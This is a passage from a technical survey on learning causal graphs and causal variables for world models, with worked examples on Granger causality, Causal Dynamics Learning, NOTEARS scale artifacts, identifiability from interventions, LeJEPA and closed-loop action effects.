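Time-ordered recordings can replace many of these experiments when every arrow runs from one time step to the next. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proves that one test is then enough to decide whether each arrow exists. Variable i at time t directly causes variable j at time t+1 if the two are dependent given the action and all other state variables at time t.

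The proof needs the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, a fully observed state that contains everything relevant from the past, and no arrows between variables in the same time step. Each variable must also influence its own next value, and the next values must be independent of one another given the current state and action.

This is close to a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in the 1960s. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y that already use the past of Y and of the other recorded variables. The definition concerns prediction, and Granger causality can differ from causation in several ways.

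One is a hidden confounder. Suppose an approaching storm W moves a barometer B after one hour and brings rain R after two:

B(t+1) := W(t) + e_B
R(t+2) := W(t) + e_R

where W is drawn afresh each hour and all the variances are 1. If nobody records W, the best prediction of R(t+2) is 0.5 × B(t+1). The barometer Granger-causes the rain, with a coefficient of 0.5 that no amount of data will remove. Moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

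Arrows within a time step cause the opposite error, in which the test misses a real effect. If y(t+1) := x(t+1) + e and x has no memory, the past of x does not help predict y, so the test finds no arrow even though y responds fully to x. The cold house also becomes a problem again if the heater reacts between two recordings, because the recorded state then lacks the heater output that would reveal the cancellation.

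Redundant variables can also hide a cause. Wang and colleagues rule out states that include both a robot arm's joint angles and the position of its hand. The angles determine the position, so removing the position from the inputs doesn't reduce accuracy. If the position also determined the angles, removing either one alone wouldn't reduce accuracy, and the test would delete both arrows.

### Causal Dynamics Learning

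Wang and colleagues turned their test into a learning method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL). It scores a possible arrow from i to j by conditional mutual information, the average loss in log-probability when a predictor has to do without input i:

I_ij = E[log p(s_j(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) − log p(s_j(t+1) | s(t) without s_i(t), a(t))].

Suppose y(t+1) := 0.5x(t) + 0.5y(t) + e, where the noise e has variance 1 and x(t) has variance 1 given y(t). Hiding x raises the unpredictable variance of y(t+1) from 1 to 1.25, so the score is ½ ln 1.25, or about 0.11. If the variance of x(t) given y(t) were only 0.01, the score would be about 0.001, and a threshold of 0.01 would delete a genuine arrow. The score therefore depends on how much the cause varied in the recordings as well as on the mechanism.

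The method works as follows:

1. For each variable to be predicted, a network turns the action and every current variable into separate lists of features.
2. A mask can set the features of any input to minus infinity. The network combines the inputs by taking the largest value of each feature, so a masked input drops out.
3. Training asks for predictions from all the inputs, from all but one chosen at random, and from the inputs that currently count as causes.
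4. On held-out recordings, the program computes I_ij and keeps the arrow if the score reaches the threshold.
5. A separate policy collects more data. It receives a reward for reaching states where the predictor with all the inputs beats the one restricted to the supposed causes, since the graph probably has a mistake there.

The masks save a great deal of work, because one network per variable replaces one network per pair.

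Wang and colleagues tested CDL on a simulated robot arm at a table with three cubes and three randomly moving markers that affected nothing. CDL classified 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows correctly. The researchers then moved the markers to positions absent from the training data. Models that use every input for every prediction became much less accurate, by 60 to 90% in some of the more complex settings, while CDL did about as well as before. This is good evidence that CDL was right to ignore the markers. It is weaker evidence for the arrows CDL kept, because nobody separately set the variables they connect.

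In CDL, an arrow means that one variable's current value improves the prediction of another's next value, given the action and the rest of the state. The most important assumption for reading this arrow as causal is that the state is fully observed. If the state included the barometer and the rain but not the storm, and kept the last barometer reading, CDL would draw the same false arrow from the barometer to the rain as Granger's test.

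### Sparsity penalties and attention

Another approach is to train the mask together with the predictor and add a fixed penalty for every arrow. An arrow then means that an input reduced the prediction error by more than the penalty. This recovers the causes only if the smallest set of inputs that predicts well is the set of direct causes. Time order and full observation make that plausible, but Wang and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind came with no guarantee.

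They also found the penalty hard to set. Suppose a collision happens in one step out of a hundred, and knowing the other object's position then improves the log-probability by 1. The average gain per step is 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 would remove the arrow, even though a robot planning a collision needs it. A smaller penalty might keep a decoy that is slightly useful in every step. On the robot table, the penalty method they compared with CDL classified 84.4% of the arrows correctly. When inputs are redundant, CDL's test deletes both arrows, while a penalty tends to keep whichever input is easier to use, which need not be the cause.

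Some researchers read arrows from attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from its inputs. Such an arrow means that the network used one input when it updated another. Ordinary attention gives every input some weight, so researchers have to pick a cut-off or train a mask that forces small weights to zero. Calling the result causal requires the same assumptions as for a penalty, plus the assumption that a large weight reflects a real contribution to the prediction. Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Process Models*, add that attention cannot give every input zero weight, as it would need to for an object with nothing near it.

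### Learning graphs that depend on the state

Zhao and colleagues learn a Meta-Causal Graph, with its separate graphs for locked and unlocked doors, by training an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each state into a list of numbers and matches that list to the nearest of several learned prototypes. For each prototype, the decoder then outputs a probability for every possible arrow. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises graphs with more arrows.

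The penalty separates the kinds of state. If pooling the data keeps every arrow, grouping locked and unlocked states together gives the locked ones an arrow they don't need, so keeping them apart incurs a smaller penalty. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to prove that the learned grouping matches the true one, except possibly for the names of the groups, and that extra prototypes do no harm.

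The assumption about pooled data resembles faithfulness and can fail similarly. Pressing the accelerator moves a car forward in one gear and backward in another. A learner that looks for an average effect in equal amounts of data from both gears would find none.

The agent intervenes to find the direction of the arrows. It prefers states where the arrow probabilities are most uncertain. There it sets a variable and checks whether accounting for the intervention made the next value of another variable easier to predict. If so, training raises the probability of that arrow, and otherwise lowers it. An arrow therefore means that one variable helps to predict another in this kind of state and, where the agent has tested it, that setting the first made a difference. This supports a causal reading better than prediction alone does, provided the agent can set the variable without disturbing others.

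The experiments only partly support the interventions. In one simulated chemistry task with two noisy variables, removing the step that Zhao and colleagues call intervention verification lowered accuracy on unfamiliar states from 63% to 48%. In another task, with four noisy variables, removing it raised accuracy from 49.8% to 50.6%. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the 63% had a standard deviation of 14 points.

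Orujlu and colleagues go further and build a new graph at every time step. Their Causal Process Models represent objects and the forces between them. One controller selects a pair of objects that interact, and another determines whether the resulting force affects one of them or both. Reinforcement learning trains the controllers to choose arrows that reduce prediction error, with a small penalty for each arrow. Balls that are far apart have no arrows between them.

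An arrow here means that the benefit of passing information from one object to another at that moment outweighed the penalty for doing so. Two built-in restrictions support the causal reading: every force joins exactly two objects and can affect only the objects that produced it. These restrictions are sensible for collisions, but they are assumptions about physics that training does not test. The causal reading also assumes that the image encoder has found the right objects.

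Orujlu and colleagues compared the learned arrows with the true ones in a simulation where heavy objects push lighter ones. With three objects, the model found only 40% of the real pushes. When a push occurred, 85% of the model's arrows ran from the heavier object to the lighter one. Yet its ten-step predictions were generally better than those of competing models, so a model evidently doesn't need most of the true arrows to predict well over ten steps.

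### Learning the units instead of the causes

Around 2018, researchers began using gradient descent to search for a whole graph, adjusting the strengths of all possible arrows at once while penalising loops. The best-known algorithm, NOTEARS, recovered simulated graphs remarkably well, including graphs that passive data should determine only up to equivalence. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of this success to the scale of the variables.

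In a typical simulation, each variable adds its own noise to what it receives from its causes, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. In the graphs that Reisach and colleagues simulated, the end of a directed path had more variance than its start in over 94% of cases on average. NOTEARS is sensitive to this pattern because it minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. Let A have variance 1 and let B := A + N, where N also has variance 1. The graph A → B leaves an error of 1 for A, which has no causes, and 1 for B, a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, a total of 2.5, so the correct graph has the lower error. If A is instead recorded in units a tenth of the size, its variance is multiplied by 100. The correct graph then has a total error of 101 and the reversed one 52, so the change of units leads NOTEARS to favour the reversed graph.

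Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and uses the earlier ones to predict each later one. It matched NOTEARS and a similar algorithm, GOLEM. When the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, the two algorithms recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. Some clues remain after rescaling, because in simulated chains the correlation between neighbours tends to rise in the direction of the arrows, and a rule based on this still beats chance.

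Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, report that Ng and colleagues dispute this explanation. They object that NOTEARS assumes equal noise variances and that rescaling breaks this assumption, so the method shouldn't be expected to work afterwards. That may explain the failure, but it doesn't make the method safer to use on variables whose units were chosen for convenience.

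Lohse and Wahl found the same pattern in simulated time series, which matters for world models. They traced it largely to arrows within a time step, so a learner that allows only arrows between steps has less to gain from it. They also examined two real systems with known causes. In river data, variance tended to fall along the causal order, so an algorithm that sorted by increasing variance would tend to reverse that order. In a laboratory device built for testing causal methods, variance rose along the causal order. Lohse and Wahl conclude that scale may carry real causal information, while *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) takes the same results as a sign that the simulated patterns are unrealistic.

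### Interventional data that a learner does not use

Data that settle the sign of an effect are of little use if the learner ignores them. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied this problem in simulated worlds of 5 to 12 variables. In each test world, a hidden variable pushes X up and Y down, while X itself pushes Y up. Passive records therefore show a negative correlation although the true effect is positive. In one world, the correlation was −0.86, but setting X showed an effect of +0.53.

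Xun trained language-model-style transformers with 25.7 million parameters from scratch on such worlds. Each question gave the model a few records from one world and asked for the value of Y under do(X = x). The models compared here trained only on interventional questions and differed in the records they saw alongside each one. The results for 50 test worlds were:

| Records supplied with the question | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Reversed direction |
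|---|---|---|---|
| Passive only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Passive and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about what chance would produce, since even a perfect line-fitter would get roughly 9% of the signs wrong from records this noisy. The 29 reversals in the first row are not very surprising, because passive records of that world cannot determine the direction when the confounder is hidden. The middle row is more troubling, because those models had records of what happened when somebody set X. Doubling the number of those records did not help. When Xun erased the passive records and left the trained model unchanged, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds.

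More interventional training did not fix the problem. As the share of interventional training rose from zero to 100%, the effects predicted by models that saw only passive records grew from 0.169 to 0.384 in size, but the sign stayed wrong. A 0.93-billion-parameter model given mixed records still reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it produced readable answers, compared with 3 of 50 for a model given only interventional records. The larger models were hardly better at causal reasoning, though, since even the one given only interventional records predicted almost no effect in 33 of 50 worlds.

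The 41 correct answers are also somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because X raised Y in every test world and the training worlds shared this bias. On confounded problems adapted from CLadder, a set of textbook causal questions, the smaller models gave the wrong sign for 24 or 25 of the 27 negative effects. Xun then retrained them on worlds with randomly chosen signs. On worlds like those in training, the model with interventional records recovered 74% of the true slope, so it had learned to infer the direction from the evidence. The model with mixed records recovered none of it. On CLadder, even the model with interventional records still tended towards positive answers.

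## What the data can settle when the variables are learned too

A camera pointed at the heater, the thermometer and the meter records pixels, not variables such as temperature. Learning a causal graph from images therefore means finding the variables as well as the arrows, which researchers call causal representation learning. Most of them assume that hidden variables z produce each image x through a fixed but unknown function, x = g(z), and that g is smooth and loses no information, so anyone who knew g could recover z from x.

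### Why pixels do not determine the variables

Let z_1 and z_2 be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

w_1 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2
w_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2

The new variables w are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that rotates w back and then applies g produces the same images with the same probabilities. Even if we know that the hidden variables are independent, we can't tell from the images whether they are z or w.

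Other distributions don't help if g can be any smooth function. We can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and stretch the results however we like. Independent component analysis, which recovers independent variables from mixtures, works when the mixture is linear and the variables are non-Gaussian, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear mixtures have no unique solution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives an example of ambiguity beyond rotations, in which each point turns about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from it. This winds the plane into a spiral but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.

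Causal variables usually depend on one another, which makes them harder to identify. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that the noise terms of an SCM can always replace its variables. With H := U_H and T := 2H + U_T, a decoder can produce the same images of the room from U_H and U_T as from H and T. A model that learns the noise terms represents the heater setting and the part of the temperature that the heater doesn't explain. These are independent, so the learned graph has no arrow, yet the model fits every passive image.

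### One system, two graphs

Time order settled many arrows when the variables were given, but it doesn't fix the variables. Suppose a video shows two flickering lamps, with each lamp's brightness measured from its usual level:

z_1(t+1) := 0.7z_1(t) + e_1
z_2(t+1) := 0.5z_2(t) + e_2

where the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Neither lamp affects the other. In the rotated variables, the same system is

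w_1(t+1) := 0.6w_1(t) + 0.1w_2(t) + noise
w_2(t+1) := 0.1w_1(t) + 0.6w_2(t) + noise,

and the two noise terms are again independent with variance 1. This graph has arrows in both directions. If the lamps are at (1, 0), the first model predicts (0.7, 0) on average. The second starts from w = (0.71, 0.71), predicts (0.49, 0.49) and converts this back to (0.7, 0). Like the heater chain and its reversal, the two models give every passive recording the same probability.

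Raising w_1 and leaving w_2 alone means brightening the first lamp and dimming the second by the same amount. The rotated equations correctly predict what happens next, so the rotated model isn't exactly false. The mistake is to read w_1 as the first lamp. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that causal variables are the ones on which interventions are defined, and the video doesn't show that a person can turn one lamp's knob without touching the other.

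One way to recover the lamps is to assume that the hidden variables evolve separately, with independent noise, and that they persist to different degrees. After a rotation by an angle θ, the cross coefficients are 0.1 × sin 2θ. They are zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and those rotations at most swap the lamps or flip their signs. If both lamps had a persistence of 0.6, the cross coefficients would be zero at every angle, so assuming that the variables evolve separately would not help.

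But assuming that the variables evolve separately fixes the graph in advance. Suppose two rooms share a thin wall, and at each time step each room keeps 0.6 of its own deviation from the usual temperature and gains 0.1 of its neighbour's. A learner that assumes separate evolution will return the difference and the sum of the two temperatures, with persistences of 0.5 and 0.7 and no arrows between them.

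Preferring the graph with the fewest arrows can also select the wrong graph. If the first room has a heater, the true graph has five arrows, four between temperatures (counting each room's effect on itself) and one from the heater. The rotated graph has only four, because each variable affects only itself and the heater affects both. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, construct such a rival for any symmetric matrix of coefficients.

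### Pairs of images before and after an intervention

If two models fit the same data, some transformation turns the hidden variables of one into those of the other. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that many identifiability theorems work by ruling out all but the harmless transformations.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of images. The first shows a system as it is. The second, a counterfactual in Pearl's terms, shows the same system after an intervention sets one randomly chosen variable and leaves the noise of every other variable unchanged. The pairs aren't labelled with the variable that was set.

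Their theorem assumes that:

- each intervention sets at most one variable, to a random value that doesn't depend on its causes;
- every variable is the target in some of the pairs;
- the graph has no loops and satisfies faithfulness;
- each variable's noise can be worked out from its value and its causes.

If two such models with real-valued variables give the same distribution of pairs, they have the same variables and the same graph, except that the variables may have different names and scales. With a row of dominoes, one model might number them from the front and record which are standing, while the other numbers them from the back and records which have fallen.

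In the lamp example, pairs help because setting the first lamp changes both w_1 and w_2, so the rotated model can't describe the event as an intervention on a single variable.

Even when the variables and graph are identifiable, training can fail to find them. Brehmer and colleagues first trained a model with an explicit graph, but it could get stuck at wrong graphs. The variables and the graph are each hard to learn without the other. They had more success with a model that encodes the noise terms and contains the graph only implicitly, including on simulated images of a robot arm and a set of causally connected lights. They suggest that a video of somebody acting on a system might approximate the required pairs. That seems plausible for a switch on a bench where little else changes, but less so for a busy road, where much of the noise changes between frames.

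### Separate datasets with unknown targets

Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not require paired images. Their learner gets one collection of images taken without intervention and further collections, each taken while someone was setting a single unknown variable at random. They prove that for two hidden variables, one intervention on each is enough.

Let the true graph be V_1 → V_2. Suppose a learned model with variables Z_1 and Z_2 fits all three collections, and let ψ be the function that converts its variables into the true ones, V = ψ(Z). Write p for the densities of the true variables and q for those of the learned ones, with a star for a variable that somebody is setting. Because the two models produce the same images,

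passive: q_1(z_1) q_2(z_2 | z_1) = p_1(ψ_1) p_2(ψ_2 | ψ_1) J
V_1 set: q*_1(z_1) q_2(z_2 | z_1) = p*_1(ψ_1) p_2(ψ_2 | ψ_1) J
V_2 set: q_1(z_1) q*_2(z_2) = p_1(ψ_1) p*_2(ψ_2) J

Here J is the factor by which ψ stretches areas, and so far both ψ_1 and ψ_2 may depend on both learned variables. Dividing the second line by the first gives

q*_1(z_1) / q_1(z_1) = p*_1(ψ_1) / p_1(ψ_1).

The left side doesn't contain z_2, so the right side can't depend on z_2. If the ratio p*_1/p_1 always rises or always falls as V_1 grows, as it does when only the mean of a Gaussian shifts, then ψ_1 can't depend on z_2 either, and Z_1 is V_1 on another scale.

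J is now the product of two stretches, one for each variable. The terms for the first variable cancel from the third line, which leaves

q*_2(z_2) = p*_2(ψ_2) × |∂ψ_2/∂z_2|.

So for every value of z_1, the function ψ_2 converts the same distribution q*_2 into the same distribution p*_2. A smooth, invertible function of one variable can do that in only two ways, by matching the quantiles in order or in reverse, and it can't switch between them as z_1 varies smoothly. Therefore ψ_2 doesn't depend on z_1, and Z_2 is V_2 on another scale. The direction of the arrow follows because V_1 and V_2 remain dependent after intervening on V_1 but become independent after intervening on V_2.

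This argument assumes that the learner has matched each collection to the right variable. If it has swapped them, the equations allow a false solution in rare cases. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that the mechanisms are not finely tuned to one another. In most of their two-variable simulations, the correct graph and targets also gave the best fit to held-out data.

For more than two variables, their theorem requires two different interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which collections of data share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, when each intervention targets a single variable, knowing this is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names. The theorem for more than two variables therefore assumes more knowledge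 of the targets than calling them "unknown" suggests.

The proof also fails if the causes keep some of their influence after an intervention. For example, an intervention might change only the noise in the room's temperature, while the heater still affects the temperature as before. The model with variables U_H and U_T and an empty graph can describe this intervention too.

Other theorems need fewer interventions but assume more about the equations. As von Kügelgen and colleagues describe these results, Squires and colleagues assume that both the causal model and the mixing function are linear. Ahuja and colleagues allow nonlinear causal models but require a polynomial mixing function and restrict the range of the variables. Buchholz and colleagues allow general nonlinear mixing but require linear Gaussian causal models. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*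 (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) avoids such assumptions and needs at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, but it works with measurement models and focuses on recovering the graph.

### Environments where several mechanisms change

Outside a laboratory, conditions rarely differ by one clean intervention. Ng and colleagues allow several mechanisms to change at once, without removing any arrows from the causal graph and without the learner knowing which mechanisms changed. Their main theorem assumes that each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the mechanisms vary enough across environments. For a chain of three hidden variables, their conditions require at least 13 environments.

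The learner finds the arrows by working backwards from variables with no effects. The value of such a variable enters the log-density only through its own noise term, which is quadratic, so certain third derivatives of the log-density are zero. For variables with effects, these derivatives generally vary between environments. The learner can therefore find a variable with no effects, read off its causes, remove it and repeat.

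The theorem recovers the whole graph, but the variables may stay mixed. A learned variable can be mixed with one of its parents if that parent is also a parent of all the variable's children. In a nonlinear version of the heater chain H → T → M, the heater and the temperature are recovered unmixed. The meter has no children, so its only parent, the temperature, meets the condition. The learned "meter" may therefore be a blend of the reading and the temperature, and setting that blend in the model does not simulate moving the needle, even though every arrow is correct.

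### Recordings of an agent at work

A world model usually learns from one long recording in which an agent keeps acting. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) assume that the recording includes which variables were intervened on at each step, but not those variables' values. They also assume that no variable affects another within the same time step. The model may use only one entry of the intervention record to predict each learned variable's next value, which forces it to keep the variables separate.

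Two variables can't always be separated if every intervention targets both of them or neither. An intervention also reveals only the part of a variable that it changes. Lippe and colleagues describe a ball that moves inside one of two boxes, where an intervention puts it at the same spot in the other box. The learner can find the variable "which box", but the data don't determine whether the position within the box belongs to the same variable. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery only of the part of each variable that interventions can change, and the graph between those parts may differ from the original one.

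The learned variables predicted the true ones with an average R² of 0.98 on rendered images of a teapot with changing position, rotation and lighting, compared with 0.65 for a method that assumes independent variables. Real data may be harder, since *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS failed to recover the known factors of a simple physical device. A later version, iCITRIS, allows effects within a time step, such as a switch lighting a bulb, but *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that it needs interventions that have known targets and remove all influence from those targets' causes.

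A robot's log generally records the motor command but not which variables it affected. *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) therefore does not require known targets. It assumes instead that an action can affect each variable only by switching it between two mechanisms. For a door, one mechanism applies when it is left alone and the other when the robot is pushing it.

Rotation shows why this assumption helps. Suppose an action can raise the average of z_1 by 1, that of z_2 by 1, or both. Each variable then has two possible averages, 0 and 1. The rotated variables each have three (−0.71, 0 and 0.71 for w_1, and 0, 0.71 and 1.41 for w_2), so neither meets the assumption of only two. A heater with three settings would break the assumption, because the true temperature would also have three averages.

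The theorem also requires that no two variables always switch together or always switch oppositely. With K variables, about log_2 K + 2 different actions can be enough, which is six actions for 16 variables. If the noise is additive and Gaussian, the effect of an action must also depend on the previous state, in a different way for each variable. Colliding objects usually satisfy this because each has its own speed and position.

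Once the variables are known, the graph follows from tests of conditional independence between one time step and the next, as it did when the variables were given, but these tests don't determine what the variables should be called. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model built on BISCUIT for a language model to plan with. Connecting its learned variables to words still required a few labelled examples.

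### Few arrows from the actions

Lachapelle and colleagues penalise arrows from actions to variables. This can expose a rotation, because a rotation spreads an action's effect over several variables. In the example of two rooms with one heater, the rotated model has fewer arrows overall than the true model, but it has two arrows from the heater and the true model has only one. Penalising only the heater's arrows therefore favours the true model.

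Their theorem assumes that variables don't affect each other within a time step, that the actions' influence varies enough, and that the learned graph has no more arrows from the actions than the true graph. The learned variables then match the true ones, except that one may contain some of another, but only if every action that affects the first also affects the second. In the two rooms, no action affects the second room directly, so its learned variable may contain some of the first room's temperature, while the first room's variable contains none of the second's. A separate heater in the second room would remove this mixture.

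A second theorem applies the same idea to arrows between the hidden variables over time. It requires those influences to vary, and in the linear rooms example they don't. Both theorems also require the environment's true graph to have few arrows, which a sparsity penalty can't ensure because it makes the learned graph sparse whether or not the true one is.

### When LeJEPA recovers the state

Many world models train without any record of interventions. LeJEPA trains an encoder by pulling together the representations of two related observations, such as nearby video frames. It also pushes the distribution of representations towards independent Gaussians with variance 1, which prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same representation. LeWM adds actions and a predictor to this method.

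Klindt and colleagues ask when this recovers the hidden variables. They start with N independent Gaussian variables that all persist equally:

z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Let h(z) be the representation as a function of the hidden variables. If h(z) has the required Gaussian distribution, the average squared distance between h(z') and h(z) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. It reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

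The proof splits each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d between the two observations, so with ρ = 0.9 the correlation is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any curvature therefore raises the loss, and the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian requirement then forces the linear map to be a rotation. The spiral fails because it bends the variables, even though it keeps the distribution Gaussian.

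Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only Gaussian worlds guarantee a linear result. Gaussian variables are also the ones that linear independent component analysis can't separate. LeJEPA doesn't separate them either, because it recovers them only up to a rotation.

They tested the theory on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained one encoder on images of the arm with joint angles drawn from the Gaussian process above, and others on frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals. When ρ was 0.9 or more, a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variance in the first encoder's representation. For the others, it never explained more than 50%, however far apart the paired frames were.

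The arm and the rendering were the same, so the behaviour policy determined whether the encoder recovered the state. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the policy's data caused the failure. The angles weren't Gaussian, the joints ran into their limits, and one joint moved more slowly than the other. Unequal persistence alone can cause such a failure. If two Gaussian variables have persistences of 0.9 and 0.5, and training enforces only uncorrelated outputs with variance 1, an encoder lowers its loss by replacing the second variable with the suitably scaled square of the first, which has a persistence of 0.81.

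Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to an undirected random walk. This may be hard for a robot that has to avoid breaking things, but an engineer can at least control how the data is collected.

Some planning still works when the learned coordinates are a rotation of the true ones. Rotations preserve distances, so if plans are scored only by how far the arm ends up from its goal, the best plan in the learned coordinates is also the best in the true ones. Klindt and colleagues prove this for any objective that rotations leave unchanged, provided the model also has the correct transitions for each action, which is a separate problem. In 30 Reacher tasks, straight-line plans in the first encoder's coordinates did about as well as plans made with the true joint angles. The theorem doesn't cover objectives such as "keep the elbow below 90 degrees", which refer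 to one particular axis.

Drawing a causal graph also requires identifying the axes. When the variables are equally persistent, there are no arrows between them to find, but an action that turns one joint will generally seem to move both learned coordinates. Unequal persistence separated the lamps, but LeJEPA's loss cannot use it. If the lamps' brightnesses are rescaled to variance 1, the loss depends on the sum of the persistences, which is the same for the original coordinates (0.7 + 0.5) as for coordinates rotated by 45 degrees (0.6 + 0.6). Klindt and colleagues leave causal graphs to future work.

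### What each method needs and leaves open

The guarantees below assume unlimited data, perfect training and an environment that meets the stated conditions.

| Method | Data needed | Remaining ambiguity in the variables | Does the graph follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear independent component analysis | Passive images | Rotations, spirals and many other mixtures | No |
| Separate evolution with distinct persistence | Passive video | Names and scales | No, the method assumes that there are no arrows between variables |
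| Brehmer and colleagues | Image pairs before and after setting one unknown variable, with other noise unchanged | Names and scales | Yes |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Passive images and one intervention on each variable that cuts its causes | Names and scales | Yes |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, more variables | Two such interventions on each variable, with known pairing | Names and scales | Yes |
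| Ng and colleagues | Many environments with varied mechanisms, and additive Gaussian noise | Mixing with parents that are also parents of all the variable's children | Yes |
| CITRIS | Video with known intervention targets | The parts of variables that no intervention changes | Yes, between the recovered parts, after tests across time steps |
| BISCUIT | Video with actions that switch each variable between two mechanisms, in distinct patterns | Names and scales | Yes, after tests across time steps |
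| Lachapelle and colleagues, sparse actions | Video with actions that each affect few variables | Mixing where one variable's actions all affect the other | Yes for arrows from actions, but arrows between mixed variables may be wrong |
| LeJEPA | Pairs of nearby observations of independent Gaussian variables with equal persistence | Any rotation or reflection | No |

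## Why accurate prediction does not show causal structure

Suppose a shop sets its advertising budget each week in proportion to its sales. Let z be the week's sales and a the budget, each measured from its usual level:

z(t+1) := 0.5z(t) + 0.4a(t) + e
a(t) := 0.8z(t)

The noise e has a variance of about 0.33, which keeps the variance of z at 1. Both variables are known, there is no confounder, and time order fixes the direction of every arrow. The effect of advertising still cannot be determined from the records, because the budget always follows the rule. Substituting the rule into the first equation gives z(t+1) = 0.82z(t) + e, so any model that predicts αz + βa with α + 0.8β = 0.82 fits the records as well as the true model.

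| Model | α | β | Prediction after a recorded week with z = 1 | Prediction at z = 0 under do(a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| Advertising does nothing | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Advertising does almost everything | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.0 |

To raise sales by 1 from their usual level, the shop needs a budget of 2.5. According to the third model, a budget of about 1 is enough, but that would raise sales by only 0.4. According to the second model, no budget would work. Preferring models with fewer arrows would select a wrong model here, because the true model has two arrows into next week's sales, while the models (0.82, 0) and (0, 1.025) have one each and fit equally well.

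Engineers call this a closed loop because the state feeds back into the action. Testing the models on new weeks from the same shop doesn't help, because those weeks follow the same rule.

Now suppose the shop adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its budget each week. With unlimited records, only the true coefficients give the lowest error, but the wrong ones raise it only slightly. The model in which advertising does nothing has an excess squared error of (0.4 × 0.1)² = 0.0016, about half a percent of the unavoidable error of 0.33. This is its excess on-policy error, measured on actions chosen as they were in the training data. If the budget instead varied around the rule with a variance of 1, the excess would be 0.4² = 0.16, 100 times as large.

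A linear regression would need about 800 weeks of records before the effect of advertising exceeded twice its standard error. A neural network whose training stopped half a percent above the lowest possible error could miss the effect entirely.

### When the effects of actions are identifiable

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a general version of this result for models that learn from images. The true state z has several dimensions and a standard Gaussian distribution. The learner sees only x = g(z), where g is unknown but invertible. The state follows

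z(t+1) = Az(t) + Ba(t) + ξ,

where A and B are matrices and the Gaussian noise ξ is independent of the state and the action. The behaviour policy may depend on the state, as long as states and actions are jointly Gaussian. An encoder h and a predictor F minimise the average squared distance between h(x(t+1)) and F(h(x(t)), a(t)), and the representation has to be standard Gaussian, as in LeJEPA.

Two quantities determine whether this works. The representation margin concerns the encoder. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. The margin is

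γ = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of R, that is, the predictable variance in the least and most predictable directions. A curved feature, such as the square of a variable, can have a predictable share of at most λ_max². If the margin is positive, even the least predictable direction of the true state is more predictable than any curved feature, so the encoder gains nothing by bending the state. Two variables with persistences of 0.9 and 0.5, and no effect of actions, have eigenvalues of 0.81 and 0.25. Their margin is 0.25 − 0.66, which is negative, so this argument doesn't rule out a curved encoder for them.

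The transition margin ρ measures how much the actions vary once the state is known. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the action a given the state z, which is the variance in the direction where the actions vary least. For the shop, ρ is 0 when the budget follows the rule exactly and 0.01 when the random changes are added.

Zhang and colleagues' first theorem states that if both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that minimise the loss satisfy

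h(g(z)) = Qz and F(Qz, a) = Q(Az + Ba),

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The second equation holds for every action, including ones far outside the usual range. This is possible because a Gaussian policy with ρ above zero will eventually try every action, however rarely, and F is continuous.

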